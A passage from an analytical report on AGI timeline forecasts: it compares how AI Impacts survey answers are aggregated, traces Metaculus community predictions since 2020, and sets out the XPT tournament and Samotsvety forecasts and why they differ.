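The choice also affects how the result would change if people changed their minds between rounds. If Carla came to share Ben's view, the average would reach 80% after about 38 years instead of 80 years, but the median wouldn't move. Anyone's change of mind affects the average, while the median can stay the same even if a minority change their views a lot. The median is also harder for a few people with extreme views to distort.

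### The geometric mean of odds

Some forecasting researchers recommend a third method, which converts each person's probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). It then multiplies the odds of all n people together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability.

Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts. If one person gives 1% and another gives 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first person gives 0.1% instead, a tenfold drop, the ordinary average falls only slightly, to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%.

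That is an advantage if people who give extreme probabilities have good reasons for them, and a drawback if they are overconfident. The method fails on the survey data because many respondents answered 0% or 100%. A single answer of 0% makes the combined probability 0%, a single answer of 100% makes it 100%, and the two together leave it undefined.

One remedy is to raise every probability below a lower limit to that limit, and reduce every probability above an upper limit to that limit. Adamczewski rejects this for a headline figure because the result depends on the limits chosen. But he found that the ordinary average roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10% and 90%. In effect, a forecast of 1% counts much like one of 10% in the average, which is odd in a survey that asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

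In the comments on Grilo's *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (2025), a forum post about the reanalysis, Dillon Grannis objected that at least a quarter of the experts gave a 100% chance of full automation by 2103, and said these respondents didn't seem like real experts. Grilo agreed that they were overconfident.

But the survey had no question about 2103. The fixed-years questions stopped at 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL, and the 85th percentile answers at those horizons were 95% and 60%. That means far fewer than a quarter of those respondents can have answered 100%. Most of the certainty about 2103 must come from extending people's curves beyond the dates they considered. Some respondents did answer 0% or 100%, so it is fair to call them overconfident.

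### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

FAOL was already much later than HLMI in the raw answers, so the processing didn't create the 69-year gap between their published medians. With fixed-probabilities questions, the median answers for FAOL were 40, 70 and 100 years, compared with 5, 20 and 50 for HLMI. With fixed-years questions, the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 2% for FAOL and 30% for HLMI.

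The HLMI question assumes that science continues undisrupted. That assumption could explain the gap by itself only if respondents put the chance of a permanent halt to science at nearly 40%, because the HLMI curve is at about 80% when the FAOL curve reaches 50%. Even then, the FAOL curve would have reached 20% well before 2047, but it reaches 20% in 2051.

The order of the questions may have mattered more. Between the four named occupations and the FAOL question, respondents had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and forecast when that would happen. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Someone who has just forecast a date for the job they think is hardest to automate will probably give a similar date for all jobs. The HLMI respondents weren't asked to do this. If AI Impacts asked some people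 about FAOL without the preceding questions, it could find out how much of the gap this explains.

Adamczewski regards "every task" (HLMI) and "every occupation" (FAOL) as two descriptions of the same event and argues for combining the answers. If researchers publish two medians, he expects people to repeat whichever one suits them. Of 20 works that cited the survey's 2024 preprint, seven reported a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. AI Impacts acknowledged in 2022 that leaving out the FAOL answers biased its HLMI forecast. Adamczewski adds that Grace and colleagues already combine the two question forms, which also produce very different dates.

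The comparison with the question forms is imperfect because the HLMI and FAOL questions differ in both definition and assumption, while the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions about HLMI share both. Combining the HLMI and FAOL answers also requires choosing weights. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL, and Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give each milestone equal weight. Weighting every respondent equally would have produced earlier dates.

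Opinion on FAOL is also sharply divided. For 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%, so a date between the clusters represents few people's views. A combined figure helps correct the impression of someone who would otherwise see only 2047. But it is better to keep the milestones separate when tracking change, because between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI median barely moved while the FAOL median shifted later by 28 years.

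### Three curves from the same survey

Adamczewski's summary table sets his combined curve, which uses the median and his flexible distributions, beside the two original ones.

| Curve | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 79 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 792 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 55 |

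The FAOL median in this table is six years earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published and Adamczewski gives elsewhere. He doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it has little effect on the comparison.

The 80% date of 2843 is weak evidence of what anyone expects in the 29th century, because an average can't reach 80% while a fifth of the individual curves remain near zero. Adamczewski finds that even in 2500, most respondents' curves are close to certainty, but a minority are still low enough to keep the average far below the median.

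The combined curve reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the original curves. This early date comes from the switch to the median, which removes the influence of the most doubtful respondents. Averaging the HLMI and FAOL answers could not have produced it, because the average of two curves always lies between them. The combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, 17 years later than the original HLMI curve. Part of that delay comes from including the FAOL answers, and part from removing the influence of people who expected HLMI very soon.

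Adamczewski is highly confident that his flexible curves are an improvement and moderately confident in combining the milestones. His confidence in using the median is "very low", and he chose it mainly because it gives the same answer whether it is taken over years or over probabilities. The narrow range from 2048 to 2103 depends on that choice, so it isn't evidence that researchers are more certain than the original curves suggested.

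### Which changes between rounds could come from the method

In all three rounds, AI Impacts fitted gamma curves to individual answers by squared error and averaged them, so a bias in the method would have affected each round similarly. In 2022 the team replaced "never" with the largest number of years anyone else had given, but in 2023 it used 100 million years. Grace and colleagues report that the choice of value made no difference to the 2023 results.

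The forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the processing did not cause this shift. Grace and colleagues compared the raw fixed-probabilities answers, before fitting or averaging any curves, and found that the trimmed average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years).

The raw answers for FAOL also moved earlier, by 37.5 years, with an interval of 13 to 62 years. The direction of the published 48-year shift is therefore reliable, but not its size. The 28-year move in the opposite direction between 2016 and 2022 is much weaker evidence, because it comes from comparing 97 answers with 202, on a curve so flat that a few different answers can move the median by decades.

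For narrower milestones, the combined curves can show a change that the raw answers don't. The published date for automating truck drivers moved earlier in 2023, but respondents who were given fixed probabilities gave almost the same wait as in 2022. For the AI researcher's job, however, the wait in the raw answers did shorten, by almost 22 years. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, only seven show a statistically significant change in the raw answers. All seven moved earlier, which supports a general shift toward earlier dates but not most of the shifts for individual tasks.

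The early dates need similar caution. In an appendix, Grace and colleagues put the 10% date for HLMI at 2025 in the 2016 round, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023. Between 2016 and 2023, the 10% date moved two years later while the median moved 14 years earlier. A modest change in the sample or method could produce shifts of two to four years. The averaged curve also reaches 10% early because a minority of respondents give high probabilities to the next few years. In 2023, fixed-years respondents gave HLMI within ten years a mean probability of 18% and a median of 10%.

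Comparing dates calculated by different methods would produce the largest artefact. Someone who saw a median of 2047 in January 2024 and 2073 that December might conclude that researchers had become 26 years more pessimistic, although both dates are based on answers from October 2023. The same mistake could occur with the 2024 round. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced that Adamczewski's code was publicly available, and he reports that AI Impacts plans to use it for later surveys. If AI Impacts also adopts his settings, the new dates will be comparable with those from 2023 only after someone processes the 2023 answers the same way.

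## The Metaculus forecast since 2020

The AI Impacts surveys were conducted a year or more apart. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has kept a question about AGI open since August 2020, and users can change their forecasts on any day. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, anyone can sign up to forecast. Users submit probabilities, which the site scores after the event, instead of betting money as they would on most prediction markets. About 1,900 people have answered the AGI question.

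### The two questions

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asks for the date on which a single AI system will have met four conditions. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves most of the wording as it stood in March 2026, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, supplies the rest. The system must be able to:

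- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the AI and with people, and try hard to unmask the AI;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions, using suitable robot hardware;
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions from many subjects;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

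The system must also be "unified" rather than a bundle of separate specialist programs, so that it could, for example, describe its progress while building the car.

One system must meet all four conditions, so the forecast depends on whichever takes longest. Someone who expects AI to match people at all desk work by 2028 could still answer 2032 if they don't expect it to be able to assemble the model car until then.

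A few months earlier, the user Anthony (2020) had set an easier target, without robotics, in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains that this question also has four tests, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily pass. The AI has to pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition. It also has to score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, beat three quarters of students on the SAT mathematics exam after training on fewer than ten such exams, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

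### How the site combines the forecasts

Each user draws a whole probability distribution by moving sliders. In its FAQ, Metaculus describes how it turns these into a "Community Prediction". It keeps only the latest forecast from each person, leaves out bots, and ranks the forecasts from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest. It then gives each a weight proportional to

e^√n

and combines the weighted distributions into one. According to the FAQ, it takes roughly √N new or revised forecasts to change the result substantially when N people have already answered. For 1,900 people that is about 44.

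The formula strongly favours recent forecasts. If all 1,900 forecasts were still counted, the newest 60 would carry half the total weight and the oldest 950 about two millionths. The Community Prediction is therefore close to a rolling poll of the last one or two hundred people to forecast on the question. A forecast's weight depends on its order, not its age, so an old forecast keeps its influence if few people forecast after it.

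Metaculus publishes the 25%, 50% and 75% dates, but not the 10% or 90% dates. The range from the 25% date to the 75% date covers the middle half of the probability, so it isn't comparable with the wider ranges in earlier sections. The main question runs until December 2199. The probability beyond that date, which includes the chance that AGI never arrives, was 2.7% in December 2024.

### From 2020 to early 2025

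According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast in 2020 was that AGI was about 50 years away, or around 2070. The article calls this figure a median in its text but a mean in its graph caption, and a mean could be much later than the median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also reports a fall from 50 years to five. Most of the fall had happened by May 2024, when *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) recorded a median of 2032.

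The forecast date for the weak question also moved earlier. In 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020. The date didn't move steadily in between. Figures that forecasters quoted in spring 2022, apparently for this question, rise from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021, then fall to 2036.

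From December 2024 there are enough dated readings of the main question to follow all three dates.

| Reading | 25% date | 50% date | 75% date | Gap, 25% to 75% | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Jul 2027 | Jan 2032 | Apr 2043 | 15.7 years | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | Oct 2026 | Apr 2030 | Apr 2038 | 11.5 years | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 | 16.7 years | Metaculus |
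| February 2026 | 2029 | Apr 2033 | – | – | 80,000 Hours, Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | Mar 2029 | Feb 2033 | Jun 2041 | 12.2 years | Metaculus |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | Mar 2028 | Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 | 8.5 years | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | – | Apr 2030 | – | – | Metaculus |

The December 2024 reading matches 80,000 Hours' summary at the time, which gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. The median date in the reading, 1 January 2032, is effectively the end of 2031.

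### The reversal in 2025 and the return in 2026

In 2025 the forecast moved later, after years of moving earlier. Between February and late October, the 25% date moved later by two years, the median by a little over three and the 75% date by seven. The median date was about five years away at the start of that period and more than seven and a half years away at the end. The latest median on record is October 2033, from mid-October 2025.

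The size of the reversal depends on the starting point, because February 2025 was a low. From December 2024 to late October 2025, the median moved by less than a year and a half. According to 80,000 Hours, the 25% and 50% dates both moved two years later over the year to February 2026.

The median then stayed near the start of 2033 until June 2026, apart from a dip to August 2032 that Longterm Wiki recorded in March. By autumn the median had moved more than two years earlier, and the 75% date almost five years earlier. In early December the median was 15 April 2030, eleven days later than in February 2025. Over those 22 months, the time left until the median date fell from five years to less than three and a half.

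Other forecasters changed their dates in a similar pattern, somewhat sooner. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compared the published dates of about a dozen well-known forecasters in April 2026. Several had moved their dates later during 2025, as Metaculus had, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The Metaculus forecast barely changed over those months. Its users may have been slower to update, but the questions also differ. FutureSearch tracked only cognitive work, while the Metaculus question also requires a robot to assemble a model car. Good news about software gives Metaculus users less reason to change their dates if they expect that requirement to be met last.

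The weak question behaved differently.

| Reading | 25% date | 50% date | 75% date | Years to the median | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Sep 2025 | Dec 2026 | Oct 2029 | 2.0 | Metaculus |
| September 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2027 | May 2030 | 1.6 | Metaculus |
| Mid-October 2025 | Mar 2026 | Aug 2027 | Mar 2031 | 1.8 | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | Nov 2026 | Jun 2028 | Mar 2032 | 2.0 | Metaculus |
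| Between late July and late October 2026 | Sep 2026 | Sep 2027 | Nov 2029 | about 1 | Metaculus |

For a year and a half, the median date moved later almost as fast as time passed, staying roughly two years away. In 2023 the median forecast was January 2026, but that month passed with the question still open. The median moved later while AI was improving quickly, which suggests that something other than AI's abilities was delaying the forecast date.

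### Changes in what counts

The question's wording is one possible explanation. An AI can't win a Loebner silver medal unless someone runs the contest, and a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, resolved as "Ambiguous". According to the FAQ, administrators try to replace a defunct source with a functional equivalent. Forecasters on the weak question therefore have to guess whether anyone will run a suitable test on a system whose training data included fewer than ten SAT exams, and whether the administrators will accept the result. AI could have the required abilities for some time before that happens.

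The main question leaves similar room for judgement. The Turing test must be well designed in the administrators' opinion, and a "sufficiently similar" demonstration can replace the Ferrari one. The wording has also changed. The older version, copied on Manifold, requires at least 75% in every subject of the exam-style questions as well as a 90% average, while the copy from March 2026 requires only the average. This makes the condition easier to meet, so a user who noticed could move their date earlier without any news about AI. The blogger Alexander complained in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that prediction markets and Metaculus keep surprising people with their resolution criteria, the rules for deciding what happened.

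### Who is forecasting, and when they last looked

Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI. Superforecasters who answered a similar question in 2022 gave much later dates. As with non-response in the AI Impacts surveys, a change in who takes part distorts the trend more than a constant bias does. Metaculus magnifies this distortion by giving recent forecasts more weight.

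In about a month in spring 2022, the weak question's median dropped by some six years and the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354. People asked at the time whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or newcomers had brought earlier dates. If no existing forecaster had revised, the 70 newcomers would have held almost 90% of the weight. Between the December 2024 and February 2025 readings of the main question, 62 people joined, enough to hold about 56% of the weight on the same assumption. Some existing forecasters surely revised too, so the newcomers' actual share was smaller. Still, newcomers alone could have produced much of the 21-month fall between those two readings, and part of the later rise may have come from their forecasts losing weight as others forecast after them.

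The oldest forecasts carry little weight, which limits the effect of stale forecasts. Metaculus also withdraws forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. The main question runs for 179 years, so this takes almost 18 years, and no forecast will be withdrawn before 2038 unless the user chose a shorter setting. Old forecasts that still have some influence tend to make the dates too early. For example, someone who put 20% on AGI arriving between 2021 and 2025 and never updated still has that 20% on years that passed without AGI. In December 2024, the community forecast for the weak question still put 0.4% on dates before March 2020.

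### The incentive to be accurate

Metaculus scores a question only when it resolves, which happens when the administrators declare the answer. In 2020, a forecaster who agreed with the median could expect to wait half a century for a score, with no money at stake, and so had little reason to update the forecast or think hard about its later half. The incentive is stronger with a median in 2030.

The incentive to forecast accurately may also be lopsided, because the question can resolve in the next twenty years only if AGI arrives in that time. A user who cares about their score and doesn't expect to be on the site in 2050 gains nothing from being right about a late date, and so has a reason to forecast as if AGI will come fairly soon. The Metaculus FAQ warns that questions with no clear way to resolve as "No" create bias and bad incentives. The AGI question does end in 2199, but that is too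 far off to reward anyone forecasting now. How many users think this way is unknown, and many probably enter what they believe.

### How far the track record carries

Defenders of the forecast can cite the crowd's record on resolved questions. Three Metaculus staff members, Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred, checked 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 that asked for a number or a date. They graded the yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The community scored 0.207, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. On the number and date questions, the community scored 0.096 on a comparable measure, while treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely would have scored 0.172.

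So the community does know something about AI, though neither baseline is hard to beat. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives a Brier score of 0.127 for questions on all topics, which is better than the community's score on AI questions. AI questions may be harder. The community has also revised its AGI forecast by decades, and the same analysis found a weak correlation (0.26) between larger revisions and lower accuracy.

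The larger problem is that the resolved questions were short-term ones, on matters such as company funding, new laws and hardware. The staff caution that a good record on these questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question. Skill at one kind of question also may not transfer to another. Todd found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitics, underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did.

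The track record is most relevant to the near end of the curve. In autumn 2026 the crowd gave a 25% chance of arrival by March 2028, a forecast about a year and a half ahead and similar to others it has made that have since been scored. The record provides much less evidence about the 75% date of October 2036. A staff analyst added in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on the AI questions where its ranges had performed worst. If it is making the same mistake here, the gap of eight and a half years between its 25% and 75% dates is too narrow.

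## Superforecasters in 2022 and 2023

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, but superforecasters qualify through top records in earlier tournaments. Superforecasters in a large tournament that ended in October 2022 gave a median AGI date of 2060. Less than three months later, in January 2023, a small team with similarly strong records met and gave a median of 2041, 19 years earlier.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

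The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risk of global disasters from nuclear weapons, disease, climate change and AI. The experts came from all these fields, and 32 specialised in AI.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team read another team's arguments, and its members could revise their forecasts again. Nobody can score a forecast about 2060 for decades, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for good written arguments.

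In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) reports forecasts for two questions about AGI. For "Date of Advanced AI", forecasters predicted when a single system would meet four conditions. These resemble the conditions in Metaculus' main question, but the system must play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of assembling a model Ferrari, so it needs no robotics. For the other question, forecasters estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2012–13 survey, would affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists.

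| Group | Advanced AI, 5% date | 50% date | 95% date | Bostrom affirms by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI experts | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| All experts | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

Each figure is the median of the group's answers. The earliest and latest dates are for 5% and 95%, so the superforecasters' 85-year range isn't comparable with a range from 10% to 90%. Only nine AI experts answered the date question and only five answered the Bostrom question, compared with about 30 superforecasters on each.

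If the superforecasters' probability for the Bostrom question rises evenly between 2050 and 2100, it reaches 50% around 2077, 17 years after their median for advanced AI. They apparently expected a system to pass the four tests well before Bostrom called anything AGI.

One team said its members disagreed about the date because they relied on different evidence. Those with early dates extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while the others gave more weight to some 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. Other teams pointed out that a single system had to do four unrelated tasks, and that its developers might not care about one of them, playing an old Atari game.

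A survey after the tournament implied much later dates. It defined AGI as AI that can cheaply substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly as such AI would. The median of 78 superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the median of 23 AI experts gave it 20%. The definition may not explain the whole difference, because at least 44 of those superforecasters hadn't answered the tournament's date question and the survey offered no rewards for accuracy. The survey answers were also inconsistent with each other. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. The 2060 median is for a system that passes four tests, and many of the same forecasters would probably reject it as a date for AI that can replace human workers.

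Tournament participants last revised their forecasts on 31 October 2022. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel that includes superforecasters about AGI, but it used a different definition, so the tournament has no second round of dates to compare with the first.

### What months of discussion did to disagreement

Hadshar also reports how disagreement among participants changed over the tournament, measured by the standard deviation of their median estimates. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's estimate and the group's average.

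| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of Advanced AI | down 38% | up 35% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | down 42% | up 207% |

The experts' figures could come from one or two people, because the standard deviation squares each person's distance from the average, which gives extreme answers a disproportionate influence. The figures are therefore not enough to conclude that discussion brought the superforecasters together and drove the experts apart.

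Suppose nine experts give median dates of 2035, 2038, 2040, 2043, 2046, 2050, 2055, 2060 and 2070. If the last expert alone moves to 2085, the standard deviation rises by 35%, from 11.4 years to 15.3, but the group's median stays at 2046. The effect is larger with five experts. If they give probabilities of 5%, 7%, 9%, 11% and 13%, and the last one moves to 29%, the standard deviation triples.

One team in the tournament gave extreme answers, forecasting a 55% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030 and a 100% chance for both later years. If one of the five AI experts held those views, that person's forecast would account for most of the group's standard deviation for 2030. About half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts' figure could have changed even if nobody revised a forecast.

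The same problem affected the tournament's estimates of human extinction. In the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a reader asked how superforecasters' estimates of extinction from AI by 2030 could have a median of 0.0001% and a standard deviation of 2.6. Molly Hickman, one of the tournament's analysts, replied that the figure was in percentage points. She called the standard deviation "a little misleading" for answers so far from a bell curve, which included one superforecaster's initial estimate of 21.9%.

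The superforecasters' figures are better evidence of a real change, since they come from more people and fell by similar amounts on both questions. Closer agreement doesn't make the shared date more accurate, though, and a standard deviation would also fall if only a few outliers moved closer to the rest. Reciprocal scoring may have encouraged such moves by giving everyone a reason to study what the others thought.

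The superforecasters and experts didn't converge. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group's arguments materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion about existential threats. Their median dates for advanced AI were 14 years apart at the end.

### Samotsvety's two forecasts

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group that Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started as a team on the forecasting site INFER. They later invited people with very strong records elsewhere, including a few superforecasters. In September 2022 the FTX Foundation, a charitable funder, asked the group about AGI, which it defined as AI that transforms the world as profoundly as cheap, full substitutes for human labour would (Samotsvety, 2022).

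Eleven members answered. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answer to each question and combined the rest with the geometric mean of odds, which gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Individual answers to the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%.

Samotsvety met again on 21 January 2023, after Epoch AI asked for an updated forecast to include in its literature review. This time AGI meant a system that could pass a Turing test in which judges actively tried to identify the AI. The system would have to perform as well as a person in the top 5% for general and specific knowledge who could consult experts. The team told its forecasters to follow the spirit of this definition instead of its exact wording. Eight people submitted forecasts, labelled F1 and F3 to F9.

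| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | none |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | none |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
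| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| Average | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |

The eight forecasters' 10% dates lie within three years of one another, their 50% dates within 26 years, and the six 90% dates within 175 years. F1 and F6 gave no 90% date because they saw a 10–20% chance that a catastrophe would permanently prevent AGI. The average 90% date of 2164 excludes them. Counting them as later than any date would put the median of the eight 90% forecasts between 2200 and 2250.

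In September the team had given AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042. By January its average date for a 50% chance was 2041, and its probability of AGI by 2100 had risen from 73% to 81%. The team gives several reasons for the change. Members had spent more time thinking about the subject, including whether they were hearing a biased selection of arguments. They had also used the latest AI systems, seen new applications built on them, and read that Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI.

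They had also changed how they reasoned. Some members had relied on methods that ignore the details of AI and depend only on how long people have tried without success. The simplest is Laplace's rule, which gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed after n failures. If each year from 1956, when AI research began as a field, through 2022 counts as a failed attempt, n is 67. The rule then gives a 23% chance of success within 20 years and a 50% chance within 68 years. A more elaborate version in Epoch AI's review, called semi-informative priors, gives 11% by 2050.

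Some members still gave these methods substantial weight in January, but the group as a whole had moved towards picturing AI progress year by year and asking what might interrupt it, such as a war over Taiwan. Epoch AI thinks this shift is a large part of why the dates were earlier.

The definition of AGI also changed between the two forecasts, though the team doesn't mention this as a reason for the shift. An AI could pass a hard Turing test years before it transformed the economy, so some of the shift may not reflect any change in expectations about progress. Turnover among the forecasters is a weaker explanation, because nearly the same people took part both times.

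### Two 90% dates from the same eight people

Epoch AI's review lists different dates for the team, with a 10% chance of AGI by 2024, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2104. A reader produced these dates by refitting the forecasts while updating the review. The underlying forecasts were the same, since the review describes eight Samotsvety forecasters and the Turing test definition from January. The reader fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, much as AI Impacts does, and combined the curves using the geometric mean of odds.

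| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety's averages | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 | 138 years |
| Gamma refit | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 | 80 years |

The two methods give medians two years apart and 90% dates 60 years apart. Most of that 60-year difference comes from how they combine the late answers, which are far apart. Samotsvety averaged the years, so the two answers of 2250 make its 90% date much later. The refit uses the geometric mean of odds, which gives extra weight to curves already near 100% and so makes the date earlier.

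Curve fitting also affects the combined forecast. Samotsvety got 82% for 2100 by taking the geometric mean of odds of the raw probabilities. The refit, which uses the same method to combine forecasts, gives 89% for that year, so the extra seven percentage points come from the fitted curves. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the chance of "never" that F1 and F6 described.

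The refit's 10% date of 2024 is earlier than any of the eight forecasters gave, and its 90% date is earlier than all but two of them gave. Samotsvety's average also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on whether a forecaster who vaguely expects a very late date writes 2150 or 2250. The team's 95% range for the 90% date, the average plus or minus about two standard deviations, begins in 2008, fifteen years before the meeting.

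### Why the two groups differed

80,000 Hours compares the dates by which each group gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving, which are 2047 or 2048 for the XPT superforecasters (the article gives both) and about 2029 for Samotsvety. The groups used different definitions of AGI, although the article labels them as the same. The XPT question had three requirements besides its Turing test, while Samotsvety's had only a Turing test, against a stronger human opponent. It isn't clear which definition is harder to meet, so the difference could have widened or narrowed the gap between the forecasts.

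The groups also answered at different times. The XPT closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and Samotsvety met for the second time seven weeks after it. If Samotsvety's September forecast rose evenly to 32% over 20 years, it reached 25% around 2038, about nine years before the XPT superforecasters' date. By this rough estimate, about half the gap existed before ChatGPT, and the other half appeared when Samotsvety revised its forecast and changed its definition.

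A better-matched comparison gives a similar result. The survey after the XPT used almost the same definition of AGI as Samotsvety's September forecast. Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI by 2042, while the XPT superforecasters gave 13% by 2070, 28 years later. The superforecasters also answered after Samotsvety, between November 2022 and February 2023, so many of them could have known about ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* adds that the organisers went back to a few XPT forecasters in May 2023, and most didn't want to change their minds. Timing may help explain Samotsvety's revision, but it can't explain the initial gap between the groups.

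Time spent on the question is a more promising explanation. Most Samotsvety members had read Joe Carlsmith's long report on the risk from power-seeking AI, though some had only skimmed it or watched a talk. They had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings, and about five had some expertise in AI. The XPT had 59 questions, and the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, thought this left too little discussion of each question. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as saying that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

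Superforecasters and experts in the XPT gave similar forecasts for AI's scores on three benchmarks in 2030, so their disagreement wasn't mainly about near-term test results. McCluskey infers that they disagreed about whether such scores reflect general intelligence or only training for narrow tasks. More time studying the subject might change a forecaster's mind about this, but the direction would depend on what they read.

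People study what they already think is important, so interest in AI is hard to separate from time spent on it. The XPT's AI experts, whose median was 2046, were closer to Samotsvety than to the superforecasters in their own tournament, which fits the idea that familiarity with AI leads to earlier dates. But about 42% of all the XPT's experts, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a prominent concern. The experts may have given earlier dates because they knew more about AI or because they belonged to a community that expected AGI early.

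Some members of Samotsvety had joined through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism, so Lifland calculated a separate result for the five who hadn't been highly engaged in the movement before joining. They gave AGI a 26% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 77% chance by 2100, compared with 32% and 73% for all 11 forecasters. Earlier involvement in effective altruism therefore explains little of the gap between Samotsvety and the XPT superforecasters. A shared influence could still have affected the five, because all of them had since joined a group that spent weeks discussing AI risk.

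Both groups consisted of volunteers. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the XPT's recruitment call, asked volunteers to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. A meeting about AGI dates mainly attracts people who care about AGI, whereas a tournament on four kinds of disaster attracts people for many reasons. Samotsvety warns that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part in January. With only eight forecasters, a few more sceptics could have moved the average median by several years. Two more people answering 2080, for example, would have moved it from 2041 to 2049.

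The groups' track records don't show which group to believe. Samotsvety's record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months, and the superforecasters earned theirs on similarly short-range questions. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

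## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 and 2026

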